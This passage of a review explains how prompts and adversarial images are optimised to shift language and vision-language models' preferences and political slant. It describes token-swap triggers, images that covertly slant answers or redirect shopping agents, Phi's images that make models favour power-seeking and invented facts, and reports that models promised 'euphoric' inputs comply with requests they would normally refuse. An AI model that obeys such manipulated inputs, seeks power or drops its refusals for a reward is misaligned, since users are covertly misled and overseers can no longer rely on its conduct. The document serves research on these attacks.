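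A larger step can also solve the problem. With η = 1, a single step from "new" lands exactly on "just". This may be why PEZ had little or no advantage over methods that round after every step in one test by Wen and colleagues, who tuned the step size of every method. The test used GPT-2 Large to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A fixed template alone gave 80.8% accuracy, and PEZ raised this to 88.1%. Two methods that round after every step reached 87.6% and 88.3%. A soft prompt reached 93.4%, so the restriction to real tokens removed about 40% of the possible improvement. None of the methods produced coherent English.

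### Swapping one token for another

Token-swap methods avoid the space between tokens altogether. They start from a real text, use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another, make a promising swap, and repeat. If the token at position j has embedding e_j, the estimated gain from replacing it with token w is

gain ≈ (e_w − e_j) · ∂S/∂e_j

This is the same linear approximation that image methods use, applied to a jump between two tokens. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every position. For six positions and 50,000 tokens, simple multiplication then estimates the effect of all 300,000 swaps, which would otherwise take 300,000 passes through the model. For the prompt about the tax, the estimates are:

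| Replace "new" with | Difference in embedding | Estimated gain | Actual score | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| bold | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The token swap with the highest estimated gain can lower the score, because the estimate is a linear approximation that holds only for small changes. A pixel's value can be changed by a small enough amount, but a swap covers the whole distance between two token embeddings. Practical methods therefore use the estimates only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each candidate and keep the best.

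The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to make classifiers err. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a news story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Whole words were much harder to replace without changing the meaning. When the new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and have a similar embedding, *HotFlip* could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. An amplifying swap only has to raise the score, not change the label, so more swaps might qualify, but the same restrictions would keep many of the gains small.

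Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single phrase that works on many inputs. They put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch, averaged the gradients, and replaced the tokens one position at a time while keeping several of the best candidates. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although they had banned words that express a sentiment. A single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical phrases to updating each token separately.

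The same search can also make a model more accurate. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) looked for tokens that make the correct answer more likely when a model fills in a blank after a film review. RoBERTa was right 85.2% of the time with a prompt written by hand and 91.4% with the best prompt from the search, which added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. For the smaller model BERT, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%.

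These gains are better evidence about the model than the near-perfect scores on hypocritical images, where the optimiser used the true label of every test image. Shin and colleagues added the same tokens to every review and measured accuracy on reviews they hadn't used in the search. The tokens therefore couldn't contain the answers, and the model must have used information from each review.

### Searching for text that reads naturally

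A string of unrelated words is easy to notice. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for improbable text to the search and maximised

S(x) − λ × (average surprise per token)

A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns it given the tokens before it. There is no obvious best value for λ, so the search uses eight values at once and keeps one 12-token prompt for each. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping in one token from a gradient-based shortlist, then picks the best variant for each λ. The resulting prompts range from fairly natural to very strange.

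In one test, the score was the logit of "dog" as the next token, minus the logit of its strongest competitor. Thompson and colleagues banned the word "dog" from the prompt, because otherwise the search often just repeated the target word. They measured fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise, which is about 40 for a typical 12-token piece of ordinary text. Some of the prompts from the search show the trade-off:

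| Perplexity of the prompt | Lead of "dog" over the next-best token |
|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 |
| 91 | 0.97 |
| 208 | 3.24 |
| 6,718 | 4.57 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 |

Most of the gain came while the text was still fairly natural. After that, a large loss of fluency bought very little.

Thompson and colleagues also optimised prompts to maximise the dot product between the model's activations and random directions, which is the same kind of score a political probe uses. When the prompts could be as strange as needed, they scored higher than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When the prompts were limited to a perplexity below about 400, the ordinary passages scored slightly higher. So for natural-sounding prompts, searching existing text may work as well as optimising new text. Optimisation also had the weakest effect in the middle layers. This would be a disadvantage if political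 directions behave like random ones, because early and middle layers were more useful than late ones in steering experiments on political lean.

Searches like this often get stuck. For one neuron, 60 runs from different random starts reached maximum activations anywhere from 2.4 to 10.2. Words made of two tokens are particularly hard to replace, because changing either token alone produces a non-word, and the fluency penalty prevents that step even if changing both would lead to a better word.

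### Training a text generator instead

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient through the input. A second model, the generator, has weights φ and writes prompt x with probability p_φ(x). The target model stays fixed and receives each prompt as ordinary text. Each prompt gets a score S(x) for its result, and training raises the generator's average score, Σₓ p_φ(x) S(x). The gradient has the same form as the one for the average rating of a model's replies, but it passes only through the generator's probabilities. For example, suppose the generator writes prompt A or prompt B half the time each, and they score 1 and 3. The average score is 2, and training raises it by making B more likely. The score can be any number, including an AI judge's rating of a complete reply, so the method works without white-box access. It needs many trial prompts because each one provides only a single noisy score.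 RLPrompt (Deng et al., 2022) uses this approach.

Other systems use a language model to criticise and rewrite a prompt, and some researchers call the criticism a "textual gradient". *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) finds that these systems often improve prompts, but that the comparison with gradients doesn't explain how the systems behave.

### Trigger phrases that change a social bias

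*Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest text experiment to amplifying a political lean, though it concerns social groups. The researchers gave the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, openings such as "The woman was described as". They then measured regard, meaning whether the continuation would make most people think better or worse of the group it mentions. Three copies of a classifier rated each text as negative, neutral or positive by majority vote.

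Without a trigger phrase, GPT-2 wrote more negative text about some groups than others. Sheng and colleagues then searched for phrases to put in front of the openings. Let F(r, d) be the total log-likelihood of sample texts with regard r after openings about group d. To make the model more negative about group 1 and more positive about group 2, they maximised

F(negative, 1) + F(positive, 2) − F(positive, 1) − F(negative, 2)

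Sheng and colleagues used triggers to push the model's bias in both directions for three pairs of groups, defined by gender, race and sexual orientation. Triggers pushing with the original bias amplified it, and those pushing against it induced the opposite bias. The classifier rated 1,000 texts for each group and condition, and human ratings of a smaller sample showed the same pattern. The effects varied widely between pairs. Sheng and colleagues suggest that this depends partly on the strength of the existing bias, and that discrete tokens make fine control difficult.

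They also looked for triggers that reduce bias, by making positive and neutral text more likely for both groups and negative text less likely. They tested one on DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2, with questions about people who had typically Black or typically White names:

| Average regard | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| With trigger | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

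The result held for names not used in the search, where the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02. However, most of the change was a general increase in positive text. Regard rose by 0.23 for Black names and 0.15 for White names, while the gap between them shrank by only 0.06. *ROBBIE* (2023) later used the same kind of trigger search to reduce bias in other models.

The triggers looked like nonsense but still changed what GPT-2 wrote about. One containing "Leica" and "natureconservancy" led it to write about photography and nature, and another containing "Ministers" and "UNESCO" led it to write about international relations. Part of the change in regard may therefore have come from a change of topic. A political trigger could also change the topic, for example by making a model write about wages instead of crime. To separate a change in political lean from a change of topic, researchers would need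 to compare answers to the same specific questions.

### What is missing for political lean

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that optimises a prompt's wording towards a political stance, though one may exist elsewhere. Research on the text that a model rates as most preferred deals with general preferences rather than political ones.

The closest recent work on politics compares prompts without optimising them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a model's stance on an issue changes when researchers replace a direct question with one of four other kinds of prompt, such as a question that follows a short counterargument. Mistral changed its stance most often, and Grok-3-mini was mostly stable. On two issues, the blockade of Qatar and the oppression of Palestinians, no model changed its stance under any of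 the four. The counts roughly indicate how easily wording moves each model, but they do not show whether a change strengthened, weakened or reversed the original stance. An optimised prompt might also change stances that these four kinds of prompt did not.

The evidence on shifting political lean therefore comes mainly from work on activations and images. Gurgurov and colleagues, for example, shifted models' answers in several languages by changing the outputs of selected attention heads. But changing activations doesn't always change the text, as Tam's experiments with individual features showed. Optimised images avoid the problem of discrete tokens, and in a vision-language model they can directly influence the answer's text.

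## Images optimised to slant a model's answers

A vision-language model converts a picture into a sequence of embeddings and passes them, along with the embeddings of the user's words, to an ordinary language model. Changing the pixels therefore changes part of the prompt. Because pixel values can be adjusted in tiny steps, gradient ascent works much as it does on an image classifier, but it changes a written answer instead of a label.

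Two studies provide most of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 study appeared in revised form in 2025, optimised images to give answers a chosen slant, including a Republican or Democratic one. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, used optimised images to change which option or opinion a model favours. (Phi is the name of their method, short for "preference hijacking", and not of a model.)

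### How pixels act as a soft prompt

Write E(q) for the embeddings of a question q and V(x) for the embeddings that the model's image encoder produces from a picture x. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | V(x), E(q))

This has the same form as a soft prompt followed by a user's text, with V(x) in place of the soft prompt. V(x) is not rounded to the nearest token, so small improvements are kept. The optimiser passes the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels.

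LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Lan and colleagues tested, cuts each 336 × 336 pixel picture into squares 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares, each of which becomes an embedding. A picture therefore takes up 576 places in the prompt, compared with 100 for the soft prompts that Lester and colleagues used by default.

An image is still less flexible than a true soft prompt of the same length. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the image supplies about 2.36 million numbers to the language model. Only 338,688 pixel values determine them, and the perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change. Some soft prompts that would shift a model's lean may therefore be impossible to produce with any permitted image.

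### A party slant in answers about ordinary photographs

In the situation that Zhang and colleagues have in mind, the user is the target. Someone alters a picture and puts it online, and later another person asks a vision-language model about it. Whoever altered the picture can't know what the question will be, and a fixed slogan in reply to every question would look absurd. An answer y to question q therefore has to meet two conditions:

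α(y, z) = 1 (the answer has the chosen slant z)

β(q, x, y) = 1 (the answer is a suitable reply to the question about the picture)

Both conditions are yes-or-no judgements, so neither has a useful gradient, and Zhang and colleagues built them into a set of target answers. They used 15 photographs from two standard collections. ChatGPT answered its 100 questions about each photograph, following a one-line instruction such as one to answer with Republican bias. If fewer than 80% of the answers had the requested slant, ChatGPT wrote a new set.

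The optimiser raised the average log-likelihood of these answers:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | V(x + δ), E(qᵢ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 32/255

Each target answer fits its own question, so the answers have little in common except the slant. A single perturbation that makes all of them more likely has to push the model towards the slant while the question and the picture still determine the content.

The 80% check is weaker for politics than it sounds. Its classifier was trained on US senators' tweets and labels every text Democratic or Republican, even if the text has no political content. The final test was better because ChatGPT could judge each of the models' answers as having a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or no bias.

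Zhang and colleagues tested three open models: MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use the language model Vicuna 13B, and a version of LLaVA that uses Llama-2 13B. They compared the optimised image with the clean image alone and with the clean image plus a written instruction to show the slant. The table gives the share of answers with the intended slant:

| Model | Slant | Clean image | Written instruction | Optimised image |
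|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Republican | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Democratic | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| LLaVA | Republican | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| LLaVA | Democratic | 0% | 37% | 15% |
| InstructBLIP | Republican | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| InstructBLIP | Democratic | 0% | 10% | 37% |

These models are now old and small, but Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that altered images also mislead production models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those images change what the model appears to see, which is different from giving its answers a political slant.

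The optimised images gave LLaVA's answers a political slant that the clean images did not. When shown a photograph of an apple, LLaVA said the apple was red whether the image was clean or optimised. When asked what the colour represented, it said the clean image showed a ripe apple. It said the colour stood for the redistribution of wealth when given the Democratic image, and for the blood of Americans who had died for freedom when given the Republican one.

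A model that gives these answers about an apple has brought party themes into a nonpolitical subject. This differs from a lean in the sense of a systematic tilt on political questions. The model might still give its usual answer if someone showed it the same apple and asked about rent control, but the study doesn't test this.

The 0% baseline means only that the models' ordinary answers about photographs contained no visible politics, not that the models were politically balanced. Kim and colleagues found that smaller versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna wrote political essays on the liberal side of the scale, so the Democratic images may have pushed the models towards a lean they already had but didn't show when asked about apples.

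Averaged over the three models, the Democratic and Republican images both reached exactly 30%, and both written instructions reached about 21%. If a Democratic lean in the models made them easier to push that way, the Democratic images should have worked better. The equal results are only weak evidence against that idea, because the target answers for the two parties may have differed in how easy they were to imitate, or to recognise as biased.

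### Are the images stronger than instructions?

The optimised image beat the written instruction in four of the six political comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and that an image acting as a soft prompt restores it.

Their results on language fit this explanation. LLaVA and InstructBLIP each answered in Spanish 1% of the time when asked in writing, but 21% and 37% of the time when given optimised images. MiniGPT-4 refused a written request to talk like Harry Potter but talked like him when given an optimised image. These cases count against the strong form of Lan and colleagues' argument that a model's willingness to follow instructions limits this kind of method.

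Still, the comparison gives the images an advantage, because each one was optimised for 2,000 steps on 40 questions about that picture, while the written instruction was one plain, untuned sentence. A better sentence might have closed much of the gap, and in some cases the plain one already worked far better than the image. InstructBLIP gave informal answers 99% of the time when told to and only 21% of the time with an optimised image. The results therefore show that the images are stronger than one particular instruction on some targets, but not that they are stronger than instructions in general.

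### Did the answers still fit the question?

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was relevant to the question and the original picture, since a slant would be easy to notice if the answers were nonsense. With the political images, 93% of MiniGPT-4's answers were relevant, as were 96% of LLaVA's and 100% of InstructBLIP's. They also tested an older kind of image, optimised towards a fixed set of harmful texts under the same perturbation budget, and none of the resulting answers were relevant. The question-and-answer data therefore probably kept the answers on topic, since the small budget alone was not enough.

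They report slant and relevance separately, but the two figures together give a minimum for the overlap. If 45% of MiniGPT-4's answers had the Republican slant and at most about 7% were irrelevant, then at least about 38% were both slanted and relevant.

In another test, each model was asked whether the correct label described the altered picture. The models answered yes 82%, 94% and 93% of the time for the political images, compared with 69%, 100% and 93% for clean images. So they could still identify the pictures' contents about as well as before.

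Measurements inside the image encoder are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures. For comparison, they also compared the original with an unrelated picture and with ordinary edits of the original, such as blurred or mirrored versions.

| Compared with the original | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
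| Ordinary edits | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.427 |
| Political images | 0.568 | 0.355 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.181 |

The researchers describe the drop in score relative to ordinary edits, averaged over all their targets, as slight. For two of the three models, though, the political images' scores were closer to the unrelated picture's score than to those of the ordinary edits. Some change in the embeddings is unavoidable, because the image can only slant the answers through them. But with a change this large, the evidence that the images kept their content comes mainly from the models' answers.

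The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is even weaker. On a measure of pixel-level similarity where identical pictures score 1, the political images scored about 0.35 to 0.36 and ordinary edits 0.38 to 0.39. Mirroring a photograph moves almost every pixel, so the result scores badly but still looks natural, whereas a perturbation with a similar score could look much worse. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether users find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive.

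### Raising one answer against its opposite

The political images were optimised only towards target answers. Lan and colleagues also gave the optimiser an answer to move away from. For a picture of a city, the target answer might call city life hectic and overwhelming, while the opposite answer calls it vibrant. The opposite answer usually matches what the model writes without interference.

Their score adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self, so that it rewards change relative to the starting point. In Phi the weights never change, and the comparison is between the same model with the altered picture and with the clean one. Let r⁺ be the wanted answer, r⁻ the opposite one and h the perturbation, and define

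u = β log [p(r⁺ | x + h, q) / p(r⁺ | x, q)] − β log [p(r⁻ | x + h, q) / p(r⁻ | x, q)]

The optimiser maximises the average of log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β sets how quickly the score levels off. Changes to the image were limited to 16/255 in the L∞ norm, half of what Zhang and colleagues allowed.

The score is easier to understand in terms of the margin M, the log-likelihood of the wanted answer minus that of the opposite one. The expression for u simplifies to

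u = β [M(altered picture) − M(clean picture)]

so only the gain in the margin counts. Suppose the wanted answer starts with a log-likelihood of −60 and the opposite one with −40, and an altered picture moves them to −50 and −45. The margin has risen from −20 to −5. With β = 0.1, u is 1.5 and σ(u) is 0.82, a large improvement on the starting value of 0.5. Yet the opposite answer is still the more likely of the two. A good score on this objective doesn't guarantee that the preference has turned round, so the answers need separate measurement.

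This design has an advantage for amplification, although Lan and colleagues didn't set out to use it for that. The gradient is

∇ log σ(u) = β (1 − σ(u)) ∇M

At the start, u is zero for every pair, so the multiplier is β/2 however strongly the model favours or opposes the wanted answer. By contrast, a plain log-likelihood in a forced choice gives almost no gradient once the wanted answer has a probability of 98%. The DPO multiplier shrinks only as a pair's margin grows from its starting value. With β = 0.1, a gain of 30 cuts the multiplier to about a tenth of its initial value, so pairs that have gained less get more weight.

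### What Phi changed

Lan and colleagues tested nine preferences. For three, the questions were unrelated to the picture and concerned wealth, power, or matters where the target was a made-up answer. Another three concerned opinions of a pictured city, pizza or person, and the target was criticism. For the other three, the researchers showed the model two scenes side by side, such as a soldier and a family, and asked which it preferred.

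They measured the results in two ways. In a forced choice, the model had to pick between the wanted and the opposite answer, labelled A and B. For open replies, GPT-4o gave a rating from 1 (the opposite preference) to 5 (the wanted preference, in detail). They compared optimised images with clean ones, and with a system prompt, a written instruction placed ahead of the conversation that asks for the wanted preference. The table gives the share of forced choices that went to the wanted answer on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B:

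| Wanted preference | LLaVA: clean | LLaVA: system prompt | LLaVA: Phi | Llama: clean | Llama: system prompt | Llama: Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks wealth | 46.0% | 73.5% | 89.0% | 50.0% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Seeks power | 56.0% | 62.0% | 97.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 89.0% |
| Invents facts | 38.5% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Criticises city | 18.5% | 31.5% | 74.1% | 1.9% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
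| Criticises pizza | 11.8% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Criticises person | 0.0% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Technology over nature | 38.6% | 59.1% | 77.3% | 27.3% | 63.6% | 90.9% |
| War over peace | 27.3% | 38.2% | 67.3% | 14.6% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Power over humility | 42.2% | 57.8% | 64.4% | 37.8% | 64.4% | 75.6% |

The tests on the six preferences that depend on a picture were attempts at reversal, because both models started below 50% on all of them. Ten of the twelve results ended above 50%, and the other two, LLaVA on the pizza and Llama on the person, ended at exactly 50%. On a third model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the images pushed four of the six above 50% and only weakened the original preference in the other two. Lan and colleagues write that images can manipulate preferences arbitrarily, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

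The test sets for the picture tasks were also small. Llama's 50.0% on the person task is 15 out of 30 answers. Each task used the same single picture for optimisation and testing, though separate experiments found patterns that also work on new pictures.

A system prompt did better than the image in one case in the table, when Llama had to criticise the person (83.3% against 50.0%). In the open replies for that case, though, the image did better, with an average rating of 3.13 against 1.86 for the system prompt. For the city, the system prompt moved Llama to the critical option half the time but left its open replies at 1.48, while the image raised them to 3.77. When given a written instruction to be critical, Llama often picked the critical option but mostly kept writing favourable descriptions.

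The image's advantage in open replies comes partly from the method, because the image was optimised on full written answers and the instructions to GPT-4o included an example of the wanted answer. The forced choice is a more independent test, and there an image optimised on full answers also changed which letter the model picked. The effect therefore wasn't limited to the format used in the optimisation.

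The wealth results show that the two measures can diverge widely. LLaVA's forced-choice score rose from 46% to 89%, which suggests a near-complete conversion, while its open replies showed a fairly mild change of attitude. The score for those replies rose from 1.84 to 2.89, on a scale where 2 means a neutral reply and 3 means one that accepts the pursuit of wealth within ethical limits.

The size of the permitted change also mattered, and not in proportion. Lan and colleagues repeated the city experiment on LLaVA with seven budgets:

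| Largest change per pixel value (levels out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of open replies | 1.02 | 1.43 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 4.00 | 4.07 | 4.52 |

Half of the total rise came as the budget increased from 8 to 16 levels. With a linear score, each doubling of the budget would double the gain in score, but a rating of the text doesn't have to rise in proportion. A small change to the image can raise the margin a lot while the model still gives its old answer, and a slightly larger change may then alter many answers at once.

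### Pushes along an existing tendency

None of these experiments measured a model's lean on political questions and then optimised an image to strengthen it. A few results come close to amplification in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised images for tone and style, and some of their targets were already the models' normal output. When images optimised for neutrality replaced clean ones, the share of answers with a neutral tone went from 66% to 70% on MiniGPT-4, from 84% to 85% on LLaVA and from 63% to 83% on InstructBLIP. Only the InstructBLIP increase is convincing. With 60 test questions for each of 15 photographs, MiniGPT-4's four-point gap is less than two standard errors, and the real uncertainty is larger because answers about the same photograph aren't independent.

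The rate of formal language started between 94% and 99%, then fell by two points on one model and rose by one and four points on the others. The same method raised the rate of Spanish answers from 0% to 80% on MiniGPT-4. Formality had little room to increase, and the log-likelihood also gives a weak gradient when the target is already likely. Both problems would make it harder to strengthen a lean that already shows in nearly every answer.

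LLaVA's preference for power is the only Phi result that started above half, and it rose from 56.0% to 97.5%. This is a doubtful case of amplification, because LLaVA may not have preferred power to begin with. The forced-choice test had 200 questions, and random guessing would score 56% or more about one time in twenty. With the clean image, LLaVA's open replies leaned slightly against power, averaging 1.85 on a scale where 1 is a clear rejection of power and 2 is neutral. The optimised image raised that average to 3.24.

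A direct test would first measure the model's lean by asking it policy questions with the clean picture. Researchers would then optimise one image towards that lean and another against it, under the same budget, and compare the changes on topics not used to optimise either image. The DPO form of the score should suit this better than the log-likelihood. Whole conversations would also be worth testing, because the picture stays in the prompt throughout and Lan and colleagues tested only single exchanges.

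### Choices made on a user's behalf

Some AI agents shop or book for a user by looking at a website, so an altered product picture can change what the user ends up buying. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, report a 100% success rate on three models, but success meant only that the model picked the altered picture more than 25% of the time from four options. The pictures had been deliberately worsened at the start, and 14% to 21% of them passed that mark before any optimisation. When Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, retested the method on four other open models with five products to choose from, the models picked the altered product 17.6% of the time, slightly less often than the clean one (20.7%). Their own method, which uses faint pixel changes to concentrate the model's attention on the target picture, reached 83.7%. On a mock accommodation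 site with eight listings it reached 50.5%, against 11.2% for clean pictures. Seip and Hein found that the 20.7% baseline, though close to one in five, averages over products that the models consistently favoured and others that they consistently passed over. The rise to 83.7% therefore mixes amplified preferences with reversed ones, and the average doesn't show how much of each. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) instead searches for visible, natural-looking edits that make a model prefer a picture.

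## Inputs optimised towards what a model already prefers

*AI Wellbeing*, a study by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, came closer to deliberate amplification. The researchers measured which conversations, pictures and texts a model prefers, then searched for inputs that the same model would prefer as strongly as possible, which they call euphorics. Lan and colleagues had to pick a target preference and supply answers that expressed it, whereas this search was guided by the model's own choices. The researchers also made inputs that a model likes as little as possible, though the center advises against such work without strong support from the research community.

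The study measured preferences before optimising anything, then checked several kinds of behaviour that the optimisation hadn't targeted. This makes it useful for the question of political lean, even though the preferences it measured aren't political.

### From choices to a utility

The method of measuring preferences came from an earlier project, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, to offset any effect of position, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

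*AI Wellbeing* applied the same method to a model's own conversations. The researchers put two transcripts into the model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience made it "more happy / less sad" (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). They collected such choices from 56 models, about text, images and audio clips.

Thousands of separate choices are hard to use, so the researchers summarised them with a Thurstonian model. It gives every option o a utility U(o) that varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(o) and spread σ(o). The model behaves as if it draws one value for each option and picks the higher. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

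P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. For a small example, take three conversations with these invented utilities:

| Conversation | Mean μ | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|
| The user says thank you | 1 | 0.6 |
| The user wants a table formatted | 0 | 0.8 |
| The user wants spam written | −1 | 0.8 |

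The combined spread for the thank-you and the table is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model picks the thank-you 84% of the time. It picks the thank-you over the spam 98% of the time. The gap in means between the table and the spam is also 1, but their combined spread is 1.13, so the model picks the table 81% of the time. With spreads of 1.5 and 2, a gap of 1 would mean the model picks the favoured option only 66% of the time. An option's mean therefore describes how much the model favours it, and its spread describes how erratic the model's choices about it are.

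Fitting a utility reverses this calculation, working from observed choices back to means and spreads. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used a small set of 144 scenarios, asked a model about all 10,296 possible pairs ten times each, and computed how often each scenario won. It then adjusted the means and spreads repeatedly until the predicted shares matched the observed ones as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues needed fewer queries because they chose the most informative pairs as they went.

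A good fit is informative because many patterns of choice can't be fitted well. If a model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three means can reproduce all three results. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest, so it is reasonable to speak of one ranking that existed before any optimisation.

Adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and spread, doesn't change any prediction. Choices between pairs therefore can't show where liking ends and disliking begins, so the researchers used a separate technique to place a zero point. On the resulting scale, Center for AI Safety scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro range from +2.30 for a user's positive personal reflections to −1.63 for attempts to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety rules), with coding at +0.70 and tedious tasks at −0.33.

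### Text, images and soft prompts

A fitted utility can't be the score for gradient ascent by itself, because the fit assigns numbers only to options the model has already compared, and a new image has no number until the model has made choices about it. The probability of a choice changes smoothly with the input, so gradient ascent can use it. Richard Ren, who co-wrote the study, described the target to Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, as just "what do you prefer, A or B".

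One simple score of this kind compares a candidate input x with N rivals:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(x ≻ yᵢ)

A search for an extremely preferred input needs rivals that are nearly as strong as the candidate, or it stalls once the candidate beats all ordinary inputs. If the candidate beats a rival with probability Φ(z), the slope of log Φ(z) is about 0.80 at z = 0, where the two are level, but only 0.0044 at z = 3, where the candidate already wins 99.9% of the time. The second comparison pushes the candidate upwards about 180 times less.

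The researchers made euphorics in three forms, using reinforcement learning for the text form. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Anyone could type it into a chatbot, and it is far more readable than the trigger phrases that token-swap searches produced for GPT-2.

In contrived comparisons, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* adds that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. The comparisons were hypothetical, and the search had selected the text for winning this kind of comparison. The results show how far optimisation can move a stated preference, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model would do if a life depended on its answer.

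In *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, researchers used gradients to adjust the pixels of 256 × 256 images directly. The images look like noise to people, but the models describe kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a garden with deer and butterflies. Each image has little effect on models other than the one it was optimised for.

The third form is the soft prompt, which is useful for finding out how far a preference can be pushed because it isn't restricted to real words. Soft prompts are a research tool, though, whereas a text euphoric could appear in any document given to a model.

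### Effects outside the optimised score

The optimiser received only choices, but euphorics also raised the model's self-reported happiness. To measure this, the researchers ask the model how happy an experience made it feel overall, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and tell it to answer only with a number. Euphorics also made the model's open-ended replies more positive in tone.

The tone is the easier result to explain. If a model interprets an image as kittens and a laughing baby, cheerful writing is a natural continuation. An ordinary photograph of kittens might have a similar effect, so a blank or neutral picture is too weak a control, and pleasant photographs are more useful.

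Another test gave models a tool for ending the conversation. In ordinary conversations, models tended to use it more when the fitted utility was low, although Williams notes that the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Ren told Gioino that a euphoric image made a model less likely to end the conversation. This result goes beyond cheerful wording because the model either ends the conversation or continues it.

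The researchers also let models choose repeatedly among several options, one of which led to a euphoric. The options looked alike, so a model had to learn from experience what each one led to. Gioino reports that the models came to choose the euphoric option more than half the time, and calls this a human-like level of addiction. That overstates the result. The experiment as described shows only a stable preference, like that of someone who orders the same dish at every visit to a restaurant. Evidence of addiction would need to show that models keep choosing the euphoric despite some harm, such as failure at their assigned task.

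The effect on compliance matters more for safety. When promised further exposure to a euphoric, models became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse. Gioino gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is hard to judge how serious it is. It would also help to know whether promising a different reward, such as a pleasant photograph, works equally well.

Fitted preferences may not generally work as incentives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which models produced entries for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won, and the researchers varied only whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. The utilities fitted well, predicting more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 combinations of model and subject, but the study still reports a gap between utility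 and behaviour. The two findings can both be right, because promising to fund something is different from promising an image the model has already seen, and the quality of an entry is different from a willingness to break rules. But a high utility alone isn't enough to predict that a model will work or misbehave for a reward.

Image euphorics did not lower scores on standard capability benchmarks, which counts against the idea that they simply break the model. A broken model might also make strange choices and give strange ratings, but it should get more questions wrong. However, benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure tone or judgement, so they can't rule out other changes.

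### One construct, or several that move together

Models' choices, self-reports and sentiment move together. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that they reflect "a shared underlying construct", which it calls functional wellbeing. The term "functional" leaves open whether anything feels good or bad to the model. In its *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026), the Center claims that models' expressions of happiness are more than mimicry, because independent measures agree, and agree more closely in more capable models.

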